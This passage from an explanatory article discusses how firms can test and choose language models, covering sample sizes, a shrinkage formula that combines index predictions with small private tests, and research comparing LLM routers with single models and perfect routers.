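A firm choosing between two models at the same price doesn't need this much evidence, because it has to pick one of them anyway. With the values in the first row, a test of 60 tasks would identify the better model about 80% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. That may be good enough for a choice that is easy to reverse. The larger sample makes more sense if the higher-scoring model costs more or would be hard to replace.

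The formula assumes the tasks are independent. The firm learns much less from 20 questions about one contract than from one question about each of 20 contracts. Results can also change when the firm repeats a test. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Janghoon Lee (2026) ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, and 5.37% of the results still changed between right and wrong.

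If private tasks cost as much as the index tasks did in September, running Fable and Astra on 620 tasks each would cost about $6,750, and running them on 74 tasks each would cost about $800. Paying experts to grade the answers could easily cost more, which is a good reason to test only a few models.

### The index as a starting point

A general index can provide most of the shortlist. A buyer can sensibly start with its top few models, then add the leader on the most relevant component and a much cheaper model from the frontier. The buyer should apply the strict requirements first, to avoid paying to test a model the firm can't use.

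The index is also useful after the test, especially a small one. Suppose two models each attempt 20 private tasks. Model A passes 16, or 80%, and model B passes 15, or 75%. From their index scores, the firm had expected 60% from A and 75% from B. (It could get these predictions by running a few other models on the same tasks and seeing how their results rise with the index.)

The best estimate lies between the test result and the prediction:

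estimate = prediction + k × (result − prediction)

k = V_p / (V_p + V_t)

V_p is the variance of the prediction's errors, and V_t is the variance of the test result due to the small number of tasks. If predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points, as Epoch AI's were on public benchmarks, V_p is 100. For A's result, V_t is 80 × 20 / 20, or 80. So k is 0.56, and A's estimate falls from 80% to 71%. B's result matched its prediction, so its estimate stays at 75%, and the firm should slightly prefer B even though A did better on the test.

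With 200 tasks and the same pass rates, V_t for model A would be only 8. Its estimate would be 78.5%, which would put it ahead. The index is therefore most useful when there is little local data.

The answer also depends on how well the index predicts this kind of work. If its predictions typically miss by 20 points, A's estimate from the 20 tasks is 77% and A comes out ahead after all. The more a firm's work resembles the public benchmarks, the more weight it should give the index.

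### Several models instead of one

A firm can divide its work among several models. A router is a program that chooses a model for each request, ideally the one most likely to answer it correctly. Researchers compare routers with the best single model and with a perfect router, or oracle, which succeeds whenever at least one of the models would. A perfect router can't exist in practice because it would need each model's results in advance.

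Li and colleagues tested ten routers, some on 20 small models and some on 13 leading models from 2025. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested routers on eight small models. Lee's 14 models included many of the leading ones from the summer of 2026. Lee assigned one model to each of seven types of task, such as coding or extracting data, rather than training a router.

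| Study | Best method tested | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (small models) | 3.9 points above the best single model | 23.6 points above |
| Lu and colleagues | 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router | 11.4 to 37.2 points above |
| Shihab and colleagues | 1.4 to 2.6 points above | 9.7 to 30.7 points above |
| Lee (fixed table) | 5.8 points above | 9.9 points above |

In the three studies of learned routers, the routers missed most of the possible gain. The top five methods in Lu and colleagues' study were within 0.22 points of each other on average. One of these methods simply finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Ten times as much training data, together with larger and better-trained components, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues think routers mainly learn which models are strong in general, and struggle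 to recognise questions that a usually weaker model would answer better.

The figures from *Zoom Consistency* help explain why this is so hard. When exactly one of the two models was right, it was the generalist only 17% of the time. A router that sends some of these tasks to the generalist improves on the specialist's score only if the generalist gets more than half of them right, which is about three times the rate that picking tasks at random would give. Even a perfect router would add only 5 points to the specialist's score.

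Lee's fixed table did better relative to what was possible. It answered 262 of the 294 questions correctly in both runs, compared with 245 for the best single model, and cost $3.33 per run instead of $7.69. But Lee chose the table and scored it on the same questions, which makes it look better than it would on new ones. Five different models took first place depending on the language and the scoring rule, so the best single model wasn't clear either.

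Routing may be more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested routers with the leading models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or could match its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5, including OpenRouter's commercial one, which was 24.7% less accurate even though it could choose from more models.

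Estimates of what a perfect router could do should be read with some caution. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, calculated that perfect selection among 21 models would cut errors by 54% on average, or match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops routing, and they didn't test a router that achieves this. For the 82% in their subtitle, they also assumed a free, flawless judge that picks the best of several attempts. They did correct for the common mistake of counting lucky answers as signs of specialisation.

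That mistake can be large. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) studied five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. A perfect router seemed to offer a gain of 11.3 points, but random variation alone could produce 9.6 of those points. Luck seems to matter less for more varied models. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority result from ten attempts, about 93% of the gap between the best router and a perfect one remained.

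For most firms, a fixed table like Lee's is therefore the better place to start. It is easy to check, and the private test already provides some of the results needed to build it. A learned router is worth considering only if it beats the table on new tasks by more than the results vary between identical runs. Each additional model also has to meet the firm's strict requirements, and somebody has to retest it whenever its developer updates it.

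### How organisations choose in practice

There is little public evidence on how organisations choose models, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. Contrary Research, which writes about private technology companies, cites a 2024 report by Scale, an AI data company, in which 72% of enterprises developing AI ran internal evaluations. That figure is old and doesn't show how large the tests were or whether the results changed decisions. It also covers firms that build AI systems, and firms that only buy them probably test less.

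IBM's *AI’s new benchmark rule* calls the approach "BYOB", or bring your own benchmark. IBM sells AI services to businesses, so this is better evidence of what vendors recommend than of what their customers do.

Early users brought more concrete questions to Optima. One wanted to know which model could make a finance and accounting agent ten times cheaper without a meaningful loss of quality. Another wanted the model that best matched lawyers' writing style, and a third wanted the one that could best identify elements in its own collection of images. Artificial Analysis chose these examples to promote the service, so they may not be typical, but no one could have answered these questions from an overall ranking.
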